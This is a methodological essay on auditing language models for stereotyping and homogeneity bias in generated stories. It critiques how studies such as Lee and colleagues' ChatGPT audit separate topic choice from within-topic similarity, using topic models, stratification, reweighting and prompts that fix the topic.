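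*StereoTales* finds steering even when the prompt fixes the situation. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and each model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel judged harmful. In their summary of the study, the researchers also answer the argument from real experience by treating harm and realism as separate questions. Poverty and limited schooling do go together in the world, but a model that keeps making its poor characters uneducated can still reinforce a stigma. That seems right, though the panel judged whether an association reinforces a stereotype, and nobody measured the stories' effect on readers. The panel was also about 90% White and entirely based in the UK.

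Two further studies show that the result of controlling for topic depends on what the auditor counts as a topic. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 texts from five leading models of 2023, using prompts that named no group. Half of the prompts set up an unequal pair, such as a star student who helps a struggling one, and the model chose the names. In the classroom stories, characters named Maria were the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, while characters named Sarah were the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. Shieh and colleagues report in a later summary that Claude 2.0 made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once.

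If the auditor treats tutoring as one topic, the difference between Maria's role and Sarah's remains inside that topic and can contribute to the direct effect. If struggling at school and doing well at school count as two topics, the control removes it. (The prompt fixed the roles before the model picked the names, so these figures show whom the model associates with a role. They don't show what it would write if a user asked for a story about a Latina student.)

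Lai (2026), in *Safe but scripted*, studied everyday romance using ten prompts, each with parallel versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 120 texts. Lai found no overt bias, such as treating a same-sex relationship as less serious, but found a different script for each kind of couple. The women gave each other emotional refuge, the men built a future together, and the mixed couples followed a traditional template. Because these scripts appeared under parallel prompts, matching prompts would leave them in the direct effect. An auditor who sorted the finished texts into "comfort" and "planning ahead" would remove much of the difference. The corpus is small, with 40 texts for each kind of couple, and the scripts come from a qualitative reading.

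Together, these studies make a strong case against treating a topic-controlled score as a complete measure of stereotyping. They give less support to the raw similarity score, because none of them measures how similar the texts about each group are to one another.

### Naming a group that usually goes unnamed

Both effects compare one label with another, and the comparison group's label can change the topic too. Linguists call a form unmarked when it passes as the default, like "wedding", and marked when it signals a departure from the default, like "same-sex wedding". *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) uses this distinction to measure stereotypes. Models seem to have similar defaults. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund) found that models writing stories in Swedish and English often treated dominant identities as the default.

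People writing in English seldom specify that a man is a White American, and ChatGPT appears to respond to this unusual detail when a prompt includes it. Lee and colleagues print ten randomly chosen pairs of its stories about a White American man. Seven of the 20 stories mention his privilege, and nearly all the rest are about diversity, prejudice or equality. A request for a story about "a man" seems unlikely to produce so many stories on these themes. The White American texts in the audit therefore don't show how ChatGPT writes about White men when the prompt doesn't mention race.

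Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their result conservative. If naming a group narrows its stories, then White Americans would look even more varied without the label, and the gap between them and the minority groups would be larger. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with unmarked prompts. Removing the label could also make the stories less varied, since a model may have a stock story for its default person, like the traditional template that Lai found for mixed couples.

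A better design has three kinds of prompt: one with no label, one that names the majority group and one that names the minority group. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) used this design to test 14 models. Each model supplied one word to complete sentences about people such as a neighbour, a heterosexual neighbour or a gay neighbour. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash models, the completions were negative on average for people without a label and most positive for people with a majority label such as "heterosexual", even though many readers would have assumed that label anyway. Ghosal and colleagues made the same three-way comparison and found that the topics for queer people differed both from those for unlabelled people and from those for people described as straight or cisgender. Naming an identity therefore can't explain all of the difference they found.

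### Which estimate answers which question

The choice of estimate depends on the harm that an audit is meant to detect.

| Question about harm | What to estimate | What to do about topic |
|---|---|---|
| Does naming this group make the model's texts more alike, for whatever reason? | Total effect | Let the model choose it |
| Does the model write more uniformly about the group when the user has already set the subject? | Direct effect | Set it in the prompt |
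| Does the model steer the group towards certain subjects? | Difference in topic shares | Treat it as the result |
| In real use, does naming the group make the texts more alike? | Gap between comparable requests | Hold the requested topic fixed |

An audit with open prompts should report the total effect first, because it describes what people get when they ask for a story about someone and leave the rest to the model. It should report the topic shares alongside, to show how much the topics differ between groups and whether they are stereotyped. A direct effect of zero would be reassuring for a tool in which teachers request stories on set topics. It would be much less reassuring for a chatbot that invents its own plots, because the same model could still give one group nearly all the stories about hardship.

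None of these similarity estimates can detect a group's absence. An audit that names every group in its prompts ensures the same number of texts about each, but models often represent groups unequally when the prompt names none. In the stories Shieh and colleagues generated that involved no difference in power, White characters made up between 71% and 84% of the total, depending on the model and the setting. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal of unstated gender, 23,800 times in all. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%, and in the rest the model avoided gender. Detecting this kind of underrepresentation requires prompts that name no group and a count of who appears in the generated texts.

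## Comparing groups within each topic

An auditor who already has a collection of texts can look for a direct effect without running the model again. The method is stratification, which here means sorting the texts by topic and comparing the groups inside each topic. It usually has five steps:

1. Remove the words that the prompt supplied, such as "Asian" and "woman", so that the topics don't simply reproduce the groups.
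2. Fit a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to the texts about all groups at once.
3. Choose the number of topics, usually by trying several and comparing the results.
4. Label each text with the topic that takes up the largest share of it.
5. Compute each group's mean pairwise similarity from texts with the same label, and compare the groups.

Step 2 needs a single topic model for all groups because topics from separate models don't correspond to each other. Ghosal and colleagues fitted new topics for every combination of language model and setting, so they warn readers not to compare topic divergence scores across combinations.

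### How a structural topic model works

Lee and colleagues used a structural topic model for the ChatGPT audit. *stm* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2019) describes the model and the software that fits it. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A hardship topic would give high probabilities to "adversity" and "barrier" and a low one to "recipe". A text is a mixture of topics, so one story might be 60% hardship, 30% family and 10% work.

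The model ignores word order and assumes that every text is generated in the same way. A random draw first sets the text's mix of topics. Then, for each word, one draw picks a topic from the mix and another picks a word from that topic's list. The software is given only the finished texts, so it searches for the topics and mixes that make the observed words most probable. The result can depend on where the search starts, so two runs on the same texts may produce different topics.

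The model is "structural" because it can use facts about each text, called covariates. These might be a date, an author or, in an audit, the group named in the prompt. For a text $d$ with covariates $X_d$, the topic shares $\theta_{dk}$ come from

$$\eta_d \sim \text{Normal}(X_d\gamma, \Sigma), \qquad \theta_{dk} = \frac{e^{\eta_{dk}}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_{dj}}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much each covariate raises or lowers each topic, and $\Sigma$ describes how the topics vary together. One entry of $\eta_d$ stays fixed at zero, and the second formula turns the numbers into shares that add up to 1. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) uses this set-up for experiments and includes the treatment as a covariate. In an audit, the group label would be the treatment.

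Latent Dirichlet allocation, an older topic model, has no counterpart to $\Sigma$, so it can't represent correlations between topics, as *A correlated topic model of Science* (2007) explains. Such correlations are likely in short inspirational stories, where hardship and triumph often appear together. When topics are correlated, the largest topic in a text may be only slightly larger than the next one.

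The model's prevalence covariates affect how much of a text each topic takes up, and its content covariates affect which words the text uses for that topic. This resembles dividing a similarity gap into a composition part and a within-topic part.

Using the group label as a prevalence covariate has a drawback if the auditor later sorts texts by topic, because the label then influences which topic the model assigns to a text. Suppose, for simplicity, that each text has one topic, and that the words of a certain text are twice as probable if it is about hardship as if it is not. If 42% of the texts about its group concern hardship, the chance that this one does is 59%. If only 4% do, the chance is 8%. The same words would therefore be classed as hardship for one group but not for the other. This effect is strongest for short texts, which contain few words to outweigh the group's average. Lee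 and colleagues don't state which covariates they used.

### How ChatGPT's texts divided into topics

Lee and colleagues reduced words to their stems, so that "adversity" and "adverse" counted as the same word. They removed common function words, numbers, punctuation and seven words from the prompts: "American", "man", "woman" and the four racial or ethnic labels. Their list doesn't include format names such as "story" or "biography", so some topics may partly reflect the format of the text. They tried models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 topics and chose 15.

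The two most common topics were about hardship, judging by their most probable words. The table gives the percentage of each group's 13,000 texts whose main topic was one of these two, and how much of the group's writing fell under its own most common topics.

| Group | Hardship as main topic | Number of hardship texts (approx.) | In the group's top topic | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
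| African Americans | 41.86% | 5,442 | 24% | 52% | 68% |
| Asian Americans | 26.15% | 3,400 | 15% | 41% | 57% |
| Hispanic Americans | 18.65% | 2,425 | 16% | 36% | 54% |
| White Americans | 3.57% | 464 | 22% | 50% | 70% |

ChatGPT chose hardship far more often for the minority groups. But the top five topics for White Americans covered a larger share of their texts than any other group's top five did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the minority groups had higher similarity scores simply because their texts were concentrated on fewer topics. By a rough estimate from the table, two randomly chosen texts about the same group had the same main topic 12% to 14% of the time for African and White Americans, and 8% to 10% of the time for Asian and Hispanic Americans. The White American texts were the least alike, even though they shared topics at least as often as most of the others.

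This is good evidence against explaining the difference by topic concentration alone. Texts on the White group's main topics may still be less similar to one another than texts about hardship, but the supplement doesn't name those topics, so readers can't check.

The spread figures also don't correspond to the similarity scores, because Lee and colleagues pooled all 13 formats when they measured the spread over topics but computed similarity only between texts from the same prompt. If every biography of a White American were about a career, every tragic story about a death and every romantic story about a chance meeting, the pooled texts would look widely spread even though any two texts from one prompt shared a topic. Conversely, a group could have few topics overall but an even mix of them within every format. The relevant figure is the spread within each prompt, which the researchers could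 have calculated from their labels.

### The gaps inside the hardship topics

Lee and colleagues then compared the groups within each hardship topic. In both topics, texts about African, Asian or Hispanic Americans were more alike within each group than texts about White Americans were. They concluded that shared topics explained only part of the racial gap.

The gaps appear only in charts, but the printed test statistics are enough to work out their minimum size. A t-statistic is a gap divided by its standard error, which can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the White pairs divided by the square root of their number. The reported degrees of freedom cap the number of White pairs at about 26,400 in the first topic and 4,000 in the second. For African Americans in the first topic, the t-statistic of 75 therefore implies a gap of at least 75/√26,400, or 0.46 standard deviations.

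| Compared with White Americans | Gap in the full audit | First hardship topic | Second hardship topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.33 | at least 0.46 | at least 0.45 |
| Asian Americans | 0.31 | at least 0.36 | at least 0.30 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.18 | at least 0.55 | at least 0.72 |

The units differ somewhat because the first column uses the standard deviation of all pairs, while the others use the standard deviation of White pairs within the topic. Even so, the gaps within the hardship topics are about as large as in the full audit, or larger. The Hispanic gap is the smallest in the full audit but the largest in both topics. Hispanic American texts were also the most widely spread over topics, which may have hidden part of the difference in the overall score.

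These gaps look like strong evidence of a direct effect, but there are several reasons for caution. (One is that the tests treat every pair of texts as independent evidence, which greatly overstates their certainty.)

The comparison uses 2 of the 15 topics. If we pick two texts about White Americans at random, both are about hardship only about once in 785 tries, compared with once in 6 for African Americans. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the result about the pairs that make up the White score in the main audit. The researchers' follow-up experiments, which steered ChatGPT away from hardship, partly fill this gap.

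The main analysis gave each text format its own baseline, but the comparison within topics used plain t-tests, which don't adjust for format. If the 464 White hardship texts came from a different mix of formats than the minority texts did, that difference alone could produce a gap between the groups in either direction.

The texts average 27 words, and many of those are function words excluded from the topic model. With so few words left, the model will mislabel some texts, and these errors matter most in the group with the fewest hardship texts.

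The invented similarities from earlier were the same for every group: 0.60 for two hardship texts, 0.30 for two other texts and 0.25 for a mixed pair. If the topic model labels every hardship text correctly but also puts 2% of the other texts in the hardship class, then 97% of the hardship labels are correct in a group where 42% of texts get that label, but only about half are correct in a group where 4% do. The mean similarity inside the hardship class is then 0.58 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, even though the underlying similarities and the topic model's error rates are the same for both.

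These labeling errors could explain some of the gap between White Americans and the other groups, but they don't fit the whole pattern. Such errors would make a group's hardship class purer, and so more uniform, the more hardship texts it had. African American texts should then show the largest gap and Hispanic American texts the smallest. But the Hispanic American gap was the largest in both topics, so something besides labeling errors must be making those texts alike.

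Hardship is a broad topic that includes narrower ones. If ChatGPT's hardship stories about African Americans were nearly all about racial prejudice, while those about White Americans were about illness, divorce and bankruptcy, the stories about African Americans would be more similar to one another because their subject was narrower. An auditor using more detailed topics would assign that difference to the composition part of the gap.

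However, a topic model can be too detailed. If a language model generates nearly the same story about one group a hundred times, a sufficiently fine topic model will make that story its own topic, and controlling for topic will remove the repetition from the comparison. Auditors should therefore report how the result changes as they increase the number of topics.

Lee and colleagues write that the bias was "partly attributable to shared topics" but don't say how large that part was, so readers can't tell whether topic accounts for a tenth of the 0.33 gap or most of it. A gap within two topics isn't enough to estimate topic's share. They could have estimated it with the two-part split described earlier, which needs only the topic labels and embeddings they already had.

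### Topic as a control in a regression

Another option is to keep all the texts together and control for topic in a regression. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models for a preference for "us" over "them". Each model wrote 2,000 sentences, half beginning with "We are" and half with "They are", and a classifier rated them as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could simply continue these openings, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are".

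Perhaps the models just write about different things after "we" and "they". In the 2023 preprint, Hu and colleagues describe how they checked this. They fitted structural topic models with 20, 40, 60 and 80 topics to the sentences from 51 models, and chose 60 because that version best predicted text held back from the fitting. The topics did differ between the two kinds of sentence. The researchers then added each sentence's topic to the regression, which in simplified form is

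$$\log \frac{P(\text{positive})}{1 - P(\text{positive})} = \alpha + \beta \, \text{Ingroup} + \gamma_{\text{topic}} + \text{other controls}$$

where "Ingroup" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 otherwise, and the other controls are sentence length and variety of vocabulary. With topic held fixed, 44 of the 51 models still favoured "we" and 37 were still hostile to "they". The researchers judged that the effects were largely the same, and in the published article they left topic out of the main regressions for simplicity.

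That judgement is a little generous for hostility. Without the topic control, 50 of 56 models (89%) showed hostility to "they"; with it, 73% did. The drop doesn't prove that topic explains the hostility in the remaining models, because the two sets of models differ and adding dozens of topics to a regression on 2,000 sentences makes any effect harder to detect. It is still a good reason to include topic in the main results.

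The design doesn't carry over directly to similarity, because a similarity score belongs to a pair of texts rather than to one sentence with one topic. The regression must therefore control for the pair's combination of topics. With 15 topics there are 120 combinations, 15 of one topic with itself and 105 of two different topics. A regression that includes them all can use every pair, unlike a comparison within hardship alone. But it produces a single estimate of the gap between groups, weighted toward the combinations for which both groups have many pairs. Hardship would count for little in a comparison with White Americans. Auditors who use this method should publish these implicit weights.

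Hu and colleagues also tried BERTopic, which turns texts into embeddings, clusters them, and treats each cluster as a topic. It gave very poor results, probably because the texts were so short. Hu and colleagues also worried that biases in the embeddings would carry over into the topics. BERTopic might well have the same trouble with ChatGPT's 27-word texts.

BERTopic poses another problem for similarity audits when the same encoder defines the topics and measures the similarity, because each topic then consists of texts that the encoder already places close together. For example, BERTopic might split a group's varied stories about work across five tight clusters, and comparisons within clusters would miss that variety. Ghosal and colleagues also used BERTopic, but their results don't have this circularity because they compared the groups' topic shares rather than the similarity of the texts.

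### Averaging over thousands of small topics

The most thorough stratification comes from research on news. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, asked whether news coverage would become more uniform if outlets had AI rewrite each other's articles. They took 104,761 Danish articles from 2022 and ran BERTopic separately for each day, which gave 9,267 topics. Each topic corresponds roughly to one event, such as a particular football match. They computed the mean similarity within each topic and then averaged the topics with equal weight:

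$$\bar{s}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(t,t)$$

The topic shares $p_t$ no longer appear in this formula. A topic with 50 articles counts no more than one with 5, so a collection can't score higher just because it has more articles on a topic where articles tend to be similar.

Johansen and Baumann used the same encoder for the topics and for their main similarity measure, but they checked the topics without it, by drawing pairs of articles from different outlets and looking for shared names of people, places and organizations. Of the pairs within a topic, 81% shared at least two names, compared with 3% of pairs from different topics on the same day. They also repeated the similarity measurements with other encoders and got the same main results.

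One of their comparisons shows why equal weights are not enough. They compared the full set of articles with a smaller set that left out everything based on copy from Denmark's national news agency. Mean similarity within topics was 0.838 in the full set and 0.762 in the smaller one, a gap of 0.076. The smaller set covered only 5,338 of the topics. On those topics, the full set's mean was 0.797, which reduced the gap to 0.035. More than half of the original gap therefore came from topics missing from the smaller set.

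They then checked whether the two sets were comparable on the shared topics. Articles averaged 285 words in the full set and 284 in the smaller one, and the mix of outlets was nearly the same. However, the full set averaged 12.0 articles per topic and the smaller one 9.4. No similar check exists for the ChatGPT hardship texts, though it could have shown whether the White American texts matched the others in format and length.

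The choice of topics also changed the estimated effect of AI. When AI rewrites of single articles replaced half of the full set, similarity fell by 0.010 to 0.021 on the shared topics, depending on the language model, and by 0.023 to 0.039 on topics that outlets covered mostly with agency copy. An overall average therefore depends on how many topics of each kind there are.

Audits of generated stories can adopt the weighting and the checks more easily than the tiny topics. News articles can be grouped by the real events they report, but invented stories have no such events to define a topic. Dividing 13,000 texts per group among thousands of topics would also leave few texts in each.

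### What a better stratified audit would report

Instead of giving every topic equal weight, an auditor can give all groups the same topic shares $w_t$ and ask what each group's mean similarity would then be:

$$\tilde{s}_g = \sum_t \sum_s w_t \, w_s \, c_g(t,s)$$

This reweighting uses the same shares for every group, so any difference between the reweighted scores comes from the similarities $c_g$. The formula also covers pairs on different topics.

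The choice of common shares still affects the reweighted gap. In the earlier stock hardship story example, two hardship texts scored 0.60 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. The reweighted gap is then $0.30\,w^2$, where $w$ is the common share of hardship texts. The gap is practically zero at the second group's share (4%), 0.016 at the average of the two groups' shares (23%), and 0.053 at the first group's share (42%). An auditor should have a reason for choosing particular shares, such as matching what users of a product ask for.

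Each text gets the weight $w_t / p_t$, where $w_t$ is the common share set for its topic and $p_t$ is the topic's share within the text's own group. The average hardship share across the four groups in the ChatGPT audit is 22.6%. With that as the common share, a hardship text about a White American would count 6.3 times and a pair of them about 40 times, so a few wrong labels could distort the result. The uneven weights would also reduce precision, making the 13,000 texts about White Americans only about as informative as 6,300 equally weighted ones.

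Checking the labels by hand is therefore worthwhile, and it takes little time for the smallest groups. The 464 White hardship texts total about 12,000 words, which one person could read in about an hour. The auditor should report how many of these texts are actually about hardship, and do the same for a sample from each of the other groups.

The final estimate should also reflect the remaining uncertainty about labels. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) contrasts a two-step approach, which first estimates topics and then uses them in a regression, with a model that estimates both together. The audits described here all take the two-step approach and treat the labels as known. A simple improvement is to draw several sets of plausible labels for the texts from the fitted topic model, repeat the whole comparison with each set, and report how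 much the gap changes.

The report should give the total gap, the composition part and the within-topic part under both baselines. It should cover every topic, with topic shares calculated within each prompt, and list the number of texts per group and topic. For the topic shares, it can follow Ghosal and colleagues, who test each topic separately by shuffling the group labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. They also resample the data repeatedly to get an interval for each divergence score. For similarity gaps, the resampling should draw whole texts rather than pairs.

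Some topics will have too few texts about one group to compare the groups. The auditor should either leave those topics out of the reweighted comparison and report what share of the texts about each group falls under them, or have the model generate more texts on them.

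## Repeating the audit with prompts that fix the topic

An auditor who can still run the model has a simpler option than sorting finished texts. The prompt can set the topic, so that only the group label changes. "Write a story about an Asian American man repairing a bicycle" and "Write a story about a White American man repairing a bicycle" are matched prompts. If the stories about one group are still more alike, the model's choice of topic can't be the reason, because the auditor made that choice. With $m$ topics, the average direct effect is

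$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[S(A,t) - S(B,t)\right]$$

where $S(g,t)$ is again the average similarity of two texts about group $g$ when the prompt sets topic $t$.

Fixing the topic in the prompt avoids several problems of stratification. It needs no topic model, which could mislabel short texts. Every text stays in the comparison, and a topic that the audited model rarely chooses for one group gets as many texts as any other.

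The idea of changing one detail in an otherwise fixed prompt is older than similarity audits. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) traces it to CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from software testing. The tester writes a template, swaps one name or place, and looks for a change in the output. Some recent audits fix much more than the topic. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), the prompts differ only in age, gender and nationality, and they also prescribe the answer's length and its parts, such as example phrases and a common mistake. Such a tight format leaves a model little room to vary its answers by group, so it may hide differences that would appear in freer text.

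### ChatGPT without hardship

Lee and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with ChatGPT. In one, they kept the eight groups and 13 formats of the main audit and added a sentence to every prompt: "Don't mention experiencing discrimination, hardship, or adversity." They collected 100 texts per prompt, 10,400 in all, and again compared only texts from the same prompt.

Texts about the minority groups were still more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.15 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.16 for Asian Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans.

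To check that ChatGPT had followed the instruction, the researchers searched the minority texts for "adversity" and "barrier", two words typical of the hardship topics. At least one of them appeared in 3.00% of the texts, down from 24.80% in the main audit. If these texts are spread evenly over the prompts, both texts contain one of the words in only about 1 in 1,100 pairs, far too few to produce the gaps.

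But two keywords are a weak check. The most similar pair of stories about African American men in the main audit contains neither word and would have passed the check, even though both stories are about a man who rises above prejudice and inspires others to do the same. The words can also appear in a text that isn't about hardship, as when a White American man is "breaking barriers effortlessly". Lee and colleagues don't report the keyword rate for the White American texts. Applying their topic model to the new texts would have been a better test.

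Even if ChatGPT always complied, the experiment excludes only one topic and leaves all the others open. The exclusion also forces a change of topic in far more of the texts about African Americans, since hardship had been the main topic of 42% of them and only 4% of the texts about White Americans. If most of the new texts were about the same thing, such as success at work, then one shared topic replaced another.

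Research on more recent models makes such a replacement plausible. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 44 prompts from a writing forum. An automated judge read a story and chose which of two others on the same prompt had the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same source as the first story, the judge picked it about 74% to 90% of the time for most of the models, but 31% for human writers. Telling a model what to avoid, known as negative prompting, did little to make the stories more varied. The study didn't compare social groups, so it can't show whether a ban on hardship would affect some groups more than others.

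The instruction may also have changed the texts in other ways. Every prompt now contained the words "discrimination" and "hardship", which could make ChatGPT more likely to write about those subjects despite the ban. Some prompts were nearly contradictory because they called for a tragic story without hardship or adversity. Many of ChatGPT's original stories about White American men dealt with privilege and prejudice, which a ban on discrimination might also discourage. The White American texts may therefore have changed more than the 4% figure suggests.

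### Stories about a chef

The other follow-up set the topic directly. The prompts asked for a 30-word story about a chef "preparing a special meal for a loved one" and varied only the chef's race and gender. ChatGPT wrote 100 stories for each of the eight groups. None of the 600 stories about minority chefs contained "adversity" or "barrier".

Stories about African, Asian and Hispanic American chefs were all more alike than stories about White American chefs. Lee and colleagues show the gaps only in a chart, but their t-statistics are enough to work out the sizes. The degrees of freedom imply 9,900 pairs per racial group, which means that the researchers compared men's stories with men's and women's with women's. With $n$ pairs in each of two groups, the gap in standard deviations is

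$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For Hispanic Americans, $t$ was 68.93, so the gap was 0.98. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random pair of stories about Hispanic American chefs would be more alike than a random pair about White American chefs roughly 76% of the time.

This is the most direct evidence that the uniformity of ChatGPT's writing about minority groups doesn't come only from choosing hardship as a topic more often. But the prompt specified only that the topic was cooking, and ChatGPT still chose the dish, the occasion and the loved one.

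Suppose two chef stories have a similarity of 0.80 if they feature the same dish and 0.70 if they don't, regardless of the chef's group. If two stories about group A share a dish 40% of the time and two stories about group B share one only 10% of the time, group A's mean is 0.74 and group B's is 0.71. The gap of 0.03 comes entirely from the choice of dish. The researchers don't report what the chefs cooked, but an auditor could count the dishes, or name one in the prompt and see whether the gap shrinks.

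Cooking is also an unusual choice for a neutral topic, because many dishes have strong ethnic associations. A model prompted with "Hispanic American chef" may write about a handful of well-known dishes, while "White American" suggests no particular cuisine, so the gap could be larger for cooking than for a topic like a missed train. This explanation would fit the large Hispanic gap but fits the Asian gap less well, since that gap was the smallest of the three.

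All three comparisons also depend on the same 200 stories about White American chefs. If the label "White American" made ChatGPT write unusually varied stories for this particular prompt, all three gaps would appear. Testing a single topic can't distinguish this from a general tendency. Tests with single-word completions have also found that homogeneity bias varies widely across prompts, which is another reason not to generalize from one.

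### Why the gaps can't be subtracted

Lee and colleagues standardized each set of texts separately, so the gap of 0.15 and the original gap of 0.33 are on different scales. Each gap is the raw difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of that set, which can change from one set to another. If the similarities in the no-hardship texts were twice as widely spread as in the main audit, a gap of 0.15 there would be the same raw difference as 0.30 in the main audit. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.33 therefore doesn't show how much of the difference between African and White Americans hardship explains.

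In the main audit, differences between formats made up about a third of the variance in similarity, but the chef stories all have the same format. If removing that variance were the only change, the standard deviation would fall to about 83% of its original value. A raw difference equal to 0.33 standard deviations in the main audit would then equal 0.40, although the model's behaviour would be the same.

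Gaps within one data set share a scale, though only approximately for the chef stories, where each estimate uses the spread of the two groups being compared. The numbers in the following table can therefore be compared within a column, but not across a row.

| Compared with White Americans | Main audit | No hardship | Chef stories (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
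| Asian Americans | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The Hispanic gap was about half as large as the African American gap in the main audit, but about twice as large in both follow-ups. This fits the earlier comparison within the hardship topics and strengthens the suspicion that the wide range of topics in the open prompts hid how similar the Hispanic American texts were on any one topic. An auditor who saw only the main results would misidentify the group that ChatGPT wrote about most uniformly when the topic was fixed.

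The researchers could have made the gap sizes comparable by publishing the raw cosine similarities or by dividing all three sets by the main audit's standard deviation. Even then, subtracting the chef gap from the original gap would not give topic's share of the bias, because the direct effect may differ between topics and the chef prompts cover only cooking.

### Six models and 200 templates

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, used many more prompts, made from 200 templates for 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women. One template asks for a story about a person facing a moral dilemma that includes their profession, the choice they face and their decision. Six models wrote the stories, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, none of which is current in late 2026.

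In five of the six models, stories about Black characters were more alike than stories about White characters, by at least 0.013. Chocolatine-Fusion-14B, a small open model, reversed this gap. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five models, by at least 0.025. The exception was a version of Microsoft's phi-4, also a small open model, which reversed the gender gap. These differences must be in raw cosine units, since a standardized gap of 0.013 would not be statistically significant with this number of pairs.

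The order of the groups was the same for all three GPT models. Texts about White men were the least alike, followed by those about Black men, White women and Black women. Gender therefore affected similarity more than race did in these models, whereas in the ChatGPT audit it had hardly any effect.

Whether this design holds topic fixed depends on which stories the researchers paired. They analysed 79,600 pairs per model, which is exactly the number of pairs that four groups of 200 stories produce. Each model thus wrote one story per template for each group, and every pair combines stories from two different templates. A group's score is

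$$\bar{s}_g = \frac{1}{200 \times 199}\sum_{t \neq s} c_g(t,s)$$

where $t$ and $s$ are templates. A story about a moral dilemma never meets another story about a moral dilemma.

This design balances topic across groups but doesn't hold it fixed. Every group has one story on each of the same 200 assigned subjects, so the gaps between groups can't come from differences in the assigned subjects. But with only one story per subject, the score can't measure how similar a group's stories on the same subject are. If a model wrote nearly the same dilemma story about Black women every time but varied its dilemma stories about White men, this design would miss it.

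The design can detect features that a model repeats across subjects. If a model makes Black characters resilient whether the prompt is about a dilemma, a holiday or a lost dog, their stories will be more alike across templates. A favourite first name or the repeated group label could have the same effect. The result is good evidence that something recurs in stories about Black characters and women whatever the assigned subject, but the score doesn't show what it is. The templates also leave some details to the model, such as the profession in the dilemma story, where it might make most of the women nurses.

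The chef experiment has many stories but only one topic, while the six-model study covers many topics with only one story on each.

| Data | Does the prompt set a topic? | Prompts per group | Texts per prompt | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ChatGPT audit | Mostly not | 13 | 500 | Same prompt |
| No-hardship texts | It excludes one | 13 | 100 | Same prompt |
| Chef stories | Yes | 1 | 100 | Same prompt |
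| Six-model study | Yes | 200 | 1 | Different prompts |

### Is the model more certain of its next word?

Lee and Jeon mainly wanted to know where the bias comes from. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the probability were concentrated on fewer tokens when the model wrote about Black women, the stories might come out more alike.

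They measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token, and the sum covers the top 20. Entropy is 0 when the model is sure of the next token, 1 when two tokens are equally likely and 2 when four are.

None of the six models showed a significant gender difference in entropy, although five had shown a gender gap in similarity. Two models showed a significant racial difference in entropy. DeepSeek V3's token choices were slightly more certain in text about Black characters, and Chocolatine's were less certain. Both differences match the direction of the model's racial gap in similarity, but the other four models show no such link. Lee and Jeon conclude that uncertainty about tokens doesn't explain the bias, and that researchers should look instead at training data and at how models represent groups internally.

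Average entropy can miss differences in topic choice, though, because a single word can decide what a story is about. GPT-4o mini's stories were about 42 tokens long. Suppose it chose among four equally likely professions for White characters and among three for Black characters. The chance that two stories share a profession would rise from 25% to 33%, but entropy at that word would fall by only 0.42, and the average over the story by 0.01, which is about one standard error in this study. Entropy can also be high when the content is fixed, since a model may spread probability across several words for the same idea.

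The first version of the study, from January 2025, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, proposing that differences in certainty partly explain the bias in some models. In that version, *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) showed computer-generated faces to four vision-language models and had the models write 50-token stories. GPT-4 Turbo's entropy was lower for Black faces by 0.039 and for women's faces by 0.022. Llama 3.2 showed the same pattern, GPT-4o mini showed no clear difference in average entropy, and Ovis1.6 was less certain about Black faces.

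By May, the researchers had replaced the faces with written labels, added the templates and changed most of the models. GPT-4 Turbo appears in both versions, and its racial difference in entropy disappeared in the later one. The templates may be one reason. The paper mentions no set subject for the picture stories, so entropy could have been lower for Black characters simply because GPT-4 Turbo often chose the same subject for them, which a template would prevent. The switch from faces to labels could equally be responsible. The later version is better evidence about written prompts, but it doesn't refute the earlier findings about pictures.

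### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

A matched request doesn't necessarily fix the topic. In a much larger matched experiment, *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories. Each prompt specified the storyteller (such as a grandmother or an uncle), the family's country of origin (one of 35), and whether the child was a daughter or a son. The models wrote five stories for every combination, and 62,873 remained after the researchers removed refusals and failures.

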